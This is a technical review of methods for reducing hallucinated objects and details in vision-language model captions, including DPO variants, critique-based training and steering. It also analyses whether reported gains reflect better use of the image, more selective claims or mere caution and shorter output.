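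Cen and colleagues used about 15,000 sets of draft, critique and final caption to train Qwen3-VL-8B, a recent open model. They score captions mainly with BLEU-4, which measures how many short sequences of words a caption shares with a reference:

| Model | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.1 |
| GPT-5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on final captions | 12.0 |
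| Qwen3-VL-8B, also trained on critiques and on judging captions | 18.2 |

The trained model's reported advantage over Gemini 3.1 Pro is based on BLEU-4, which measures word overlap with reference captions, not factual accuracy. The model was trained on captions that followed the same detailed writing guidelines as the references, and Gemini was not. A large part of the gap could therefore come from vocabulary and sentence structure.

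A second test comes closer to measuring accuracy. It recorded how often each model scored a video's corrected caption higher than the draft. Qwen3-VL-8B did so only 38.4% of the time before training, which is worse than chance, and 89.8% of the time afterwards. GPT-5 did so 59.5% of the time. The trained model may have learned either to spot errors or to recognise the wording of corrected captions.

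The quality of the critiques mattered a great deal. When the researchers added false corrections to them, the BLEU-4 score fell from 18.2 to 12.1. It fell to 13.4 when the critiques pointed out errors without correcting them, as in "the man is not wearing white". Critiques by Gemini 2.5 Pro were a poor substitute for human ones. They led to a score of 12.7, not far above the 10.9 from critiques it wrote without seeing the video.

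A newer model may correct captions better if the errors are marked. *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* (2026) describes a system that corrects finished captions instead of training data. A detector marks the wrong words, and a model such as GPT-5.2 rewrites the caption. When GPT-5.2 also received the image, it more often replaced a wrong word with a suitable one instead of deleting it. A rewriter without the image, like ChatGPT in ReCaption, cannot determine the right colour.

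### Learning from pairs of answers

Some methods train on a corrected answer together with the flawed original. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Let π be the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ the probability before training, y⁺ the better answer and y⁻ the worse one. The loss for each pair is

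−log σ(βΔ), where Δ = log [π(y⁺) / π(y⁻)] − log [π₀(y⁺) / π₀(y⁻)].

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point.

DPO can fail when another model has written the better answer. It in effect multiplies each answer's starting probability, so an answer that the model would almost never have written stays unlikely. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) argues that a model can never learn an answer whose starting probability is close to zero, although "never" is too strong in practice because a language model gives every answer some probability. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports that a model's most common invented details remain common after training on answers that a GPT model has corrected. The low starting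 probability of such answers may help explain why Cen and colleagues got a lower score from DPO (9.0) than from ordinary training on the same captions (12.0).

Alqahtani and colleagues reduced invented objects with this kind of training, but the reduction does not seem to have come from repairing the better answers. Two AI judges checked 8,386 pairs, and another model tried to repair the better answer in pairs that both judges had rejected. One version of the process added 244 repaired pairs and another added 746. Invented objects made up 10.4% of the objects mentioned by the model trained with 244 repairs, 12.8% with 746, and 12.0% after DPO without any judging or repairs. The versions differed in several ways, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the repairs.

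An alternative is to reward the model's own descriptions instead of training it on rewritten ones. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B in *Beyond Saying Less*. When they gave each description a single overall reward, the model learned to avoid errors by mentioning fewer objects. The published scores imply that training with GRPO, a common method of this type, reduced its coverage of objects from 50.5% to about 35%.

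The researchers got a better result by rewarding each part of a sentence separately, so that one mistake no longer lowered the reward for the rest of the description. A part that mentioned an invented object lost points, a part that mentioned a new and real object gained points, and a part that mentioned no objects lost a few. The researchers checked the objects using 5,000 training images labelled for the presence or absence of 160 kinds of object.

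After training, the rate of invented objects fell from 11.8% to 9.4%, while coverage rose from 50.5% to 69.6%. On AMBER, a separate test of descriptions, coverage rose from 64.0% to 73.2%, but the rate of invented objects hardly changed (4.9% to 4.8%). The training made the descriptions more complete without raising the rate of invented objects. However, the reward depends only on whether the objects are present, so a model could get every object's colour wrong without lowering its reward.

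## Do the gains come from the image or from a change in style?

A model that invents fewer details after training may be using its images better, leaving out what it is unsure of, or just saying less. Researchers have several ways to tell these apart, but most of their tests count invented objects and few count invented details. In many studies, part of the gain comes from the model making fewer claims or answering "no" more often. A few methods have cut errors with almost no loss of true content.

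### Three ways to make fewer errors

Suppose a model used to call a navy jacket black. If it now writes "navy", it is making better use of the evidence in the image. If it writes only "a jacket" because the jacket is in shadow, but still describes a well-lit raincoat as yellow, it has become better at selecting which details to include. If it has stopped naming the colours of clothes altogether, it has become more cautious in general.

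Better selection of claims makes a model more honest even if its vision doesn't improve, because its claims fit its own evidence more closely. A witness who stops guessing the colour of a car sees no better than before, but her statement is a better guide to what she saw. General caution doesn't have this effect, because the model drops well-supported claims along with weak ones, and those that remain are as likely as before to go beyond its evidence.

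Leaving out details can also mislead, since a reader may assume there was only one car if the description doesn't mention a second. Omitting uncertain details is therefore easier to defend as honest if the model's answers express that uncertainty when someone asks about them.

The three explanations predict different results:

| Test | Better use of the image | Better selection | General caution |
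|---|---|---|---|
| True details in descriptions | As many or more | Fewer, mainly doubtful ones lost | Fewer, whatever the evidence |
| Sensitivity (d′) on direct questions | Rises | Stays the same | Stays the same, with more "no" answers |
| Precision compared with the untrained model's most confident claims, at equal coverage | Higher | About equal | Lower |
| Descriptions of a photograph as it gets blurrier | More details survive | Omissions increase with the blur | Similar omissions at every level |
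| Preference training without images | Gain disappears | Gain mostly disappears | Gain remains |

Some cases fall between selection and caution. A model that is bad at counting might learn to stop giving numbers above five, even for pictures where it could count correctly. It could learn this rule from text alone.

### Training without the image

In preference training with DPO, a model could learn from the image why one answer is better than the other. If it does, training without the images should work much worse.

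Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, trained a small model called Bunny-v1.0-3B on 10,000 pairs of answers, once with the images and once without. They tested both versions on MMHalBench, a set of 96 questions about photographs whose answers GPT-4 scores from 0 to 6. The version trained without images scored about the same as the other, or slightly higher.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a model trained with DPO can learn which answers people prefer while ignoring the picture. But ordinary DPO produced little improvement to explain. It raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28 and reduced the share of answers with a hallucination from 58% to 56%, a difference of about two questions. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, that share rose from 57% to 65%. The experiment shows that the model learned little from the images in these pairs, but not that a change of style can produce a large gain.

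Training without images can also help for reasons unrelated to caution. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) describes first training a model on questions and answers with the pictures withheld, and then training it normally, which raised its scores on visual tests. The paper suggests that the model practices following instructions before it has to learn about images, and also learns to answer some questions from its language prior.

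To make the image matter, Wang and colleagues added pairs in which the answer stays the same and only the picture changes. With m for the original image, m′ for a randomly cropped version and the other symbols as in the DPO loss, the added loss is

−log σ(β [log (π(y⁺ | m) / π₀(y⁺ | m)) − log (π(y⁺ | m′) / π₀(y⁺ | m′))]).

Because the text is identical on both sides, the model can reduce this loss only by responding to the difference between the images. Another new term keeps the probability of the better answer from falling. The table shows results for descriptions on the AMBER test:

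| Model | Training | Mentioned objects that were invented | Descriptions with an error | Coverage of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | None | 9.8% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| Bunny-3B | DPO | 7.9% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| Bunny-3B | mDPO | 4.9% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 7.4% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO | 6.5% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | mDPO | 4.4% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

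Wang and colleagues call the loss of coverage minor, but Bunny's descriptions included 8 percentage points fewer of the objects after training than before. LLaVA's result is harder to attribute to caution, because its descriptions contained fewer invented objects and slightly more real ones.

On MMHalBench, about half of Bunny's improvement over ordinary DPO came from one of the eight question types, those with a false premise about the picture, where the average score rose from 1.50 to 4.17. Better use of the image would produce such a gain, but so would a greater readiness to contradict the user. On questions about attributes, the score fell from 3.92 before training to 3.25 with DPO and 3.08 with mDPO. There are only 12 questions of each type, so the drop could be chance, but there is no sign in these results that the method reduces invented details.

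In *Modality-Fair Preference Optimization for Trustworthy MLLM Alignment*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the two pictures harder to tell apart by adding noise only to the regions that matched important words in the better answer. After this training, the share of invented objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions fell from 7.8% to 4.1%, and coverage rose from 51.0% to 55.7%, as expected if the model was using the image better. Some of the extra coverage may have come from the text pairs, since ordinary DPO raised LLaVA's coverage by a similar amount in Wang and colleagues' study. In the newer LLaVA-1.6, invented objects fell from 9.1% to 3.1%, but coverage also fell, from 61.7% to 58.8%.

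*BTS* (2026) changes the worse answer instead of the picture. The model first answers without the image and is then trained to avoid that answer, unless it matches or contains the correct one. This is meant to penalise the language prior directly.

### Matching the style of good and bad answers

A model can also learn the wrong thing from a pair if the two answers differ in style. In many datasets, the worse answer is the model's own description and the better one is that description corrected by GPT-4. The model can then favour the better answer by imitating GPT-4's prose, whether or not it learns anything about the errors.

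Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, tried to remove this cue with a method called HA-DPO:

1. A vision-language model describes a photograph from Visual Genome, a dataset with detailed human annotations.
2. GPT-4 compares the description with the annotations and corrects its errors.
3. GPT-4 rewrites both the flawed and the corrected description, keeping the errors in one and the corrections in the other.
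4. The model trains on the rewritten pairs, along with questions and answers that GPT-4 made from them.

When training included the third step, the model stayed fluent and its scores on the POPE questions about objects improved. Training without that step damaged its fluency until it repeated the same word or sentence. The table gives results for the hardest version of POPE, with hit rates, false-yes rates and d′ calculated from the published accuracies and shares of "yes" answers. The last column shows how many sentences in the models' free descriptions of 200 photographs contained an error.

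| Model | Hit rate | False-yes rate | d′ | Sentences with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 99.7% → 78.3% | 97.1% → 27.0% | 0.8 → 1.4 | 47.3% → 44.4% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 93.9% → 86.1% | 44.9% → 24.7% | 1.68 → 1.77 | 51.2% → 49.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90.7% → 87.7% | 31.1% → 24.7% | 1.81 → 1.84 | 36.7% → 34.0% |

InstructBLIP and LLaVA became less likely to answer "yes", but their sensitivity hardly changed. MiniGPT-4 seems to have become more sensitive, although its starting value is uncertain because it had answered "no" to only 48 of the 3,000 questions. Its accuracy on these questions rose by 24 points, but the share of flawed sentences in its descriptions fell by only three. A change in its style of answering yes/no questions would explain this contrast well.

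Matching the style also does not force a model to use the image. If the flawed descriptions often mention people in the background and the corrected ones rarely do, the model can learn to avoid mentioning people in the background. Researchers could check for such cues by training a text-only classifier to pick the better answer in each pair. If the classifier did much better than chance, the model could also learn to pick the better answer without the image.

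*Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) argues that when GPT-4 rewrites both answers, the training text no longer resembles the model's own writing, so what the model learns may not carry over to its descriptions. Adding 6,000 pairs in the model's own style to HA-DPO's data reduced hallucinations further, but also more than doubled the amount of data. *HII-DPO* (2026) avoids the rewriting by taking both answers from the model itself, using images chosen to make that model hallucinate. It trains on pairs that differ as little as possible outside the false sentence.

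### Fewer errors or fewer words?

*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) shows how much caption length can matter. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi looked for attention heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B that attended less to the image when the model named an invented object. They chose 32 of the model's 1,024 heads and trained only those, using short human captions as the better answers and the model's own flawed captions as the worse ones. They also made object words less likely whenever these heads attended little to the image.

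On 400 photographs, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 37% to 23% after the selected heads were trained. The average caption also shrank from 61 words to 30, and coverage of objects fell from 78% to 70%. Training 32 random heads the same way left the error rate about the same, so the choice of heads mattered. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge that this control does not show whether the selected heads improved the use of the image or just shortened the captions.

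They also ran both versions with fixed limits on length. With a limit of 64 tokens, 28% of the untrained model's captions and 21.5% of the trained model's contained an invented object. But the untrained model's captions were still much longer, at 50 words compared with 28.

Comparing different limits gives a closer match in length:

| Version | Limit | Words per caption | Captions with an invented object | Mentioned objects that were invented |
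|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64 tokens | 49.5 | 28.0% | 10.7% |
| Trained | 128 tokens | 43.7 | 21.5% | 9.2% |

The share of mentioned objects that were invented now differs by only 1.5 percentage points, compared with six in the main results (15.6% against 9.6%). The trained model's 9.2% is within the margin of error for the untrained one. Much of the main gain therefore seems to come from stopping earlier. This comparison is rough, partly because the runs may have differed in something besides the token limit. The trained model's captions averaged 30 words with a limit of 80 tokens but 44 with a limit of 128, and raising the limit should not lengthen captions that much if most had already ended.

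Other results show that errors can fall without shorter text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, used steering instead of training. The table compares their method, MESA, with an earlier steering method called VTI:

| Model | Method | Words per description | Coverage of objects | Mentioned objects that were invented |
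|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 98.7 | 77.7% | 13.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VTI | 80.3 | 75.1% | 12.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | MESA | 93.5 | 75.8% | 8.6% |
| Qwen-VL | None | 82.4 | 72.7% | 14.3% |
| Qwen-VL | VTI | 70.1 | 72.3% | 9.3% |
| Qwen-VL | MESA | 83.7 | 72.7% | 8.2% |

Zhang and colleagues also found out why VTI shortens descriptions. They gave LLaVA the same text with and without steering, and at each step measured the gap between the score of the token that ends the text and the highest score of any other token. VTI narrowed this gap at every step, which made the model more likely to stop, while MESA left the gap almost unchanged.

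MESA's results for Qwen-VL are hard to explain by general caution, since the model wrote as much as before and covered as many objects. The model could be using the image better, or it could be choosing better what to mention, replacing doubtful objects with something else. The results show that a model can make fewer errors at the same length, but not that training on captions achieves this.

A method that reduces errors can also sharply reduce coverage, which goes unnoticed if nobody measures it. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Models Where to Deviate*, tested their steering method with parts switched off. One stripped-down version reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with an error from 33.2% to 6.5%, but coverage fell from 50.9% to 17.4%. The full method kept coverage at 50.3%, with errors in 22.9% of descriptions. On Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model, even the full method reduced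 coverage, from 64.8% to 56.4%.

### Comparing models at equal coverage

Sandhu and colleagues say the most important control missing from their study is a comparison of captions matched for length and judged by people. Matching captions for coverage would be even more informative, because captions of equal length can contain different amounts of information.

Suppose a set of photographs contains 280 details. Before training, a model makes 200 claims about the photographs, of which 140 are true. Its precision is 70% and its coverage is 50%. After training, it makes 120 claims, of which 105 are true. Its precision rises to 87.5%, but its coverage falls to 37.5%.

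To compare the two fairly, researchers could delete claims from the untrained model's descriptions until only 105 true ones remain. The result depends on which claims they delete:

| Version | True claims | False claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, claims deleted at random | 105 | 45 | 70% |
| Untrained, ends of descriptions deleted | 105 | 35 | 75% |
| Untrained, least confident claims deleted | 105 | 20 | 84% |
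| Trained | 105 | 15 | 87.5% |

If the trained model had reached only 75% precision, it would have done no better than the untrained model would by stopping early. A precision of 84% would suggest better selection of claims, because the untrained model's confidence was enough to identify which ones to drop. The last 3.5 points need another explanation, such as better use of the image, a better sense of when a claim is doubtful, or chance, given how few claims there were.

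If the confidence scores are poor, the untrained model will keep too many false claims, and the comparison will make the training look better than it is. Researchers should ask the model about each claim separately, which worked best for invented objects in Lee and colleagues' tests. They should also repeat the comparison for colours, numbers and positions, where confidence may be less reliable.

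### Changes inside the model

Training might also change how a model represents true and false descriptions. In *CHiP*, Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025) plotted the vectors that LLaVA-1.6 produced for 150 photographs and two descriptions of each, one true and one containing hallucinations. After ordinary DPO, the vectors for true and false descriptions still overlapped. When the training also included pairs of images, the true descriptions moved closer to the photographs and further from the false ones.

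This is consistent with the model making better use of the image, but the two kinds of description also differ in wording. Researchers could repeat the test, pairing each description with the wrong photograph. If the true and false descriptions were still just as far apart, the model would be separating them by their wording. Even if the separation depended on the image, that would not show that the model uses this separation when it writes.

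Attention measurements provide similar evidence. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B only on the words in its visual training data that depended most on the image. After this training, the model's attention to the image was higher in every layer, and its scores on text-only tests hardly changed.

However, more attention does not always mean better evidence. Hu and colleagues measured how far a model's attention moved from the parts of the image it had focused on while reading the request. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-VL, the difference in this shift between real and invented objects was the reverse of that in three other models, so a pattern of attention that accompanies correct answers in one model may accompany errors in another.

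Changes to internal vectors can also harm a model's writing overall. Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation*, found that earlier editing methods made descriptions more repetitive and less coherent. Their method changes fewer weights, and they report that it reduces hallucinations by 23.4% while preserving 97.4% of the model's general ability.

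### Degraded and unfamiliar images

If training improves how a model uses the image, the model should do much worse when the image is unreadable. Jiang and colleagues added heavy noise to 100 images and tested LLaVA-1.5 after preference training on text pairs alone. Its performance differed by only 9% between the clear and noisy images, which they take as a sign that it had memorised preferred answers. Running the same comparison before training would show whether training caused the small difference or the questions were easy to answer without a clear picture.

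Training for a specialised field can produce the same problem. *SurgCheck* (2026) tested LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B after extra training on questions about surgical images. Without the images, its score on questions about the action taking place fell only from 79.4 to 72.6. The wording of the questions evidently gave away many of the answers, as it did with chest X-rays.

Gains may also be smaller on pictures that differ from the training images. Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, trained LLaVA-1.5-7B partly on photographs from the COCO collection. On a test with COCO photographs, the share of responses containing an invented object fell from 53.6% to 4.7%. On MMHalBench, which uses photographs from another collection, the share of answers with a hallucination fell only from 51.0% to 44.8%. This difference may not be due to the pictures alone, because the first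 test asks for descriptions and counts only invented objects, while MMHalBench asks varied questions and counts any error. A cleaner test would score descriptions of both sets of photographs in the same way.

### Do descriptions agree with direct answers?

A model sometimes describes a potted plant and then answers "no" when asked whether there is one in the picture. Such contradictions are a useful measure of honesty, but agreement alone does not show that a model is honest, because a model that answers "yes" to every question will agree with everything it has written.

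Han and colleagues checked how informative the answers are. They turned claims from LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions into short questions, asked the model those questions, and compared 100 of its answers with the photographs. The table shows how often each answer was right:

| Type of claim | "No" was right | "Yes" was right |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | 94% | 97% |
| Attributes | 80% | 82% |
| Relations | 77% | 74% |

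The percentages are rough because there are so few answers of each type, but a "no" seems to be good evidence that the model has invented an object, and weaker but still useful evidence that it has invented a detail.

The researchers then used the disagreements to train the model. It described each image three times and answered a question about every object it had mentioned. With DPO, they trained it to favour descriptions with fewer "no" answers. They also trained it on longer answers to questions about images, and those checks covered attributes and relations.

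After training, the share of invented objects in LLaVA's descriptions on AMBER fell from 7.8% to 2.0%, while coverage fell only from 51.4% to 50.2%. This is a strong result because ranking descriptions by the *number* of "no" answers could have rewarded the model for mentioning fewer objects. The training also used no correct answers from people or a model with better vision. The model seems to have improved its descriptions by making better use of evidence that already influenced its short answers, which is close to better selection.

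The results for details are less favourable. AMBER also includes yes/no questions, and the published scores make it possible to work out how the model's answers changed:

| Type of question | False-yes rate | Hit rate | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 49% → 24% | 93% → 77% | 72.0% → 76.5% | 1.50 → 1.45 |
| Relations | 40% → 13% | 84% → 49% | 73.9% → 64.5% | 1.23 → 1.08 |

The model accepted far fewer false details but also rejected many more true ones, and its sensitivity did not improve. Accuracy on attributes rose because the model had been answering "yes" too often. On relations, it became too cautious and rejected about half of the true relations. The training therefore made descriptions more selective about objects, but made answers about details more cautious.

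AMBER's score for descriptions counts only objects, so these results do not show whether the descriptions became more reliable about colour and position. To find out, researchers could split descriptions from before and after training into single details, have people check each one against the photograph, and ask the *untrained* model about all of them. Using the untrained model for every question would keep any tendency to say "no" learned in training from affecting the comparison. If the trained model's descriptions contained fewer details that the untrained model rejects, and kept most of the true details that the untrained model accepts, the training would have made the descriptions more faithful to evidence the model already had.
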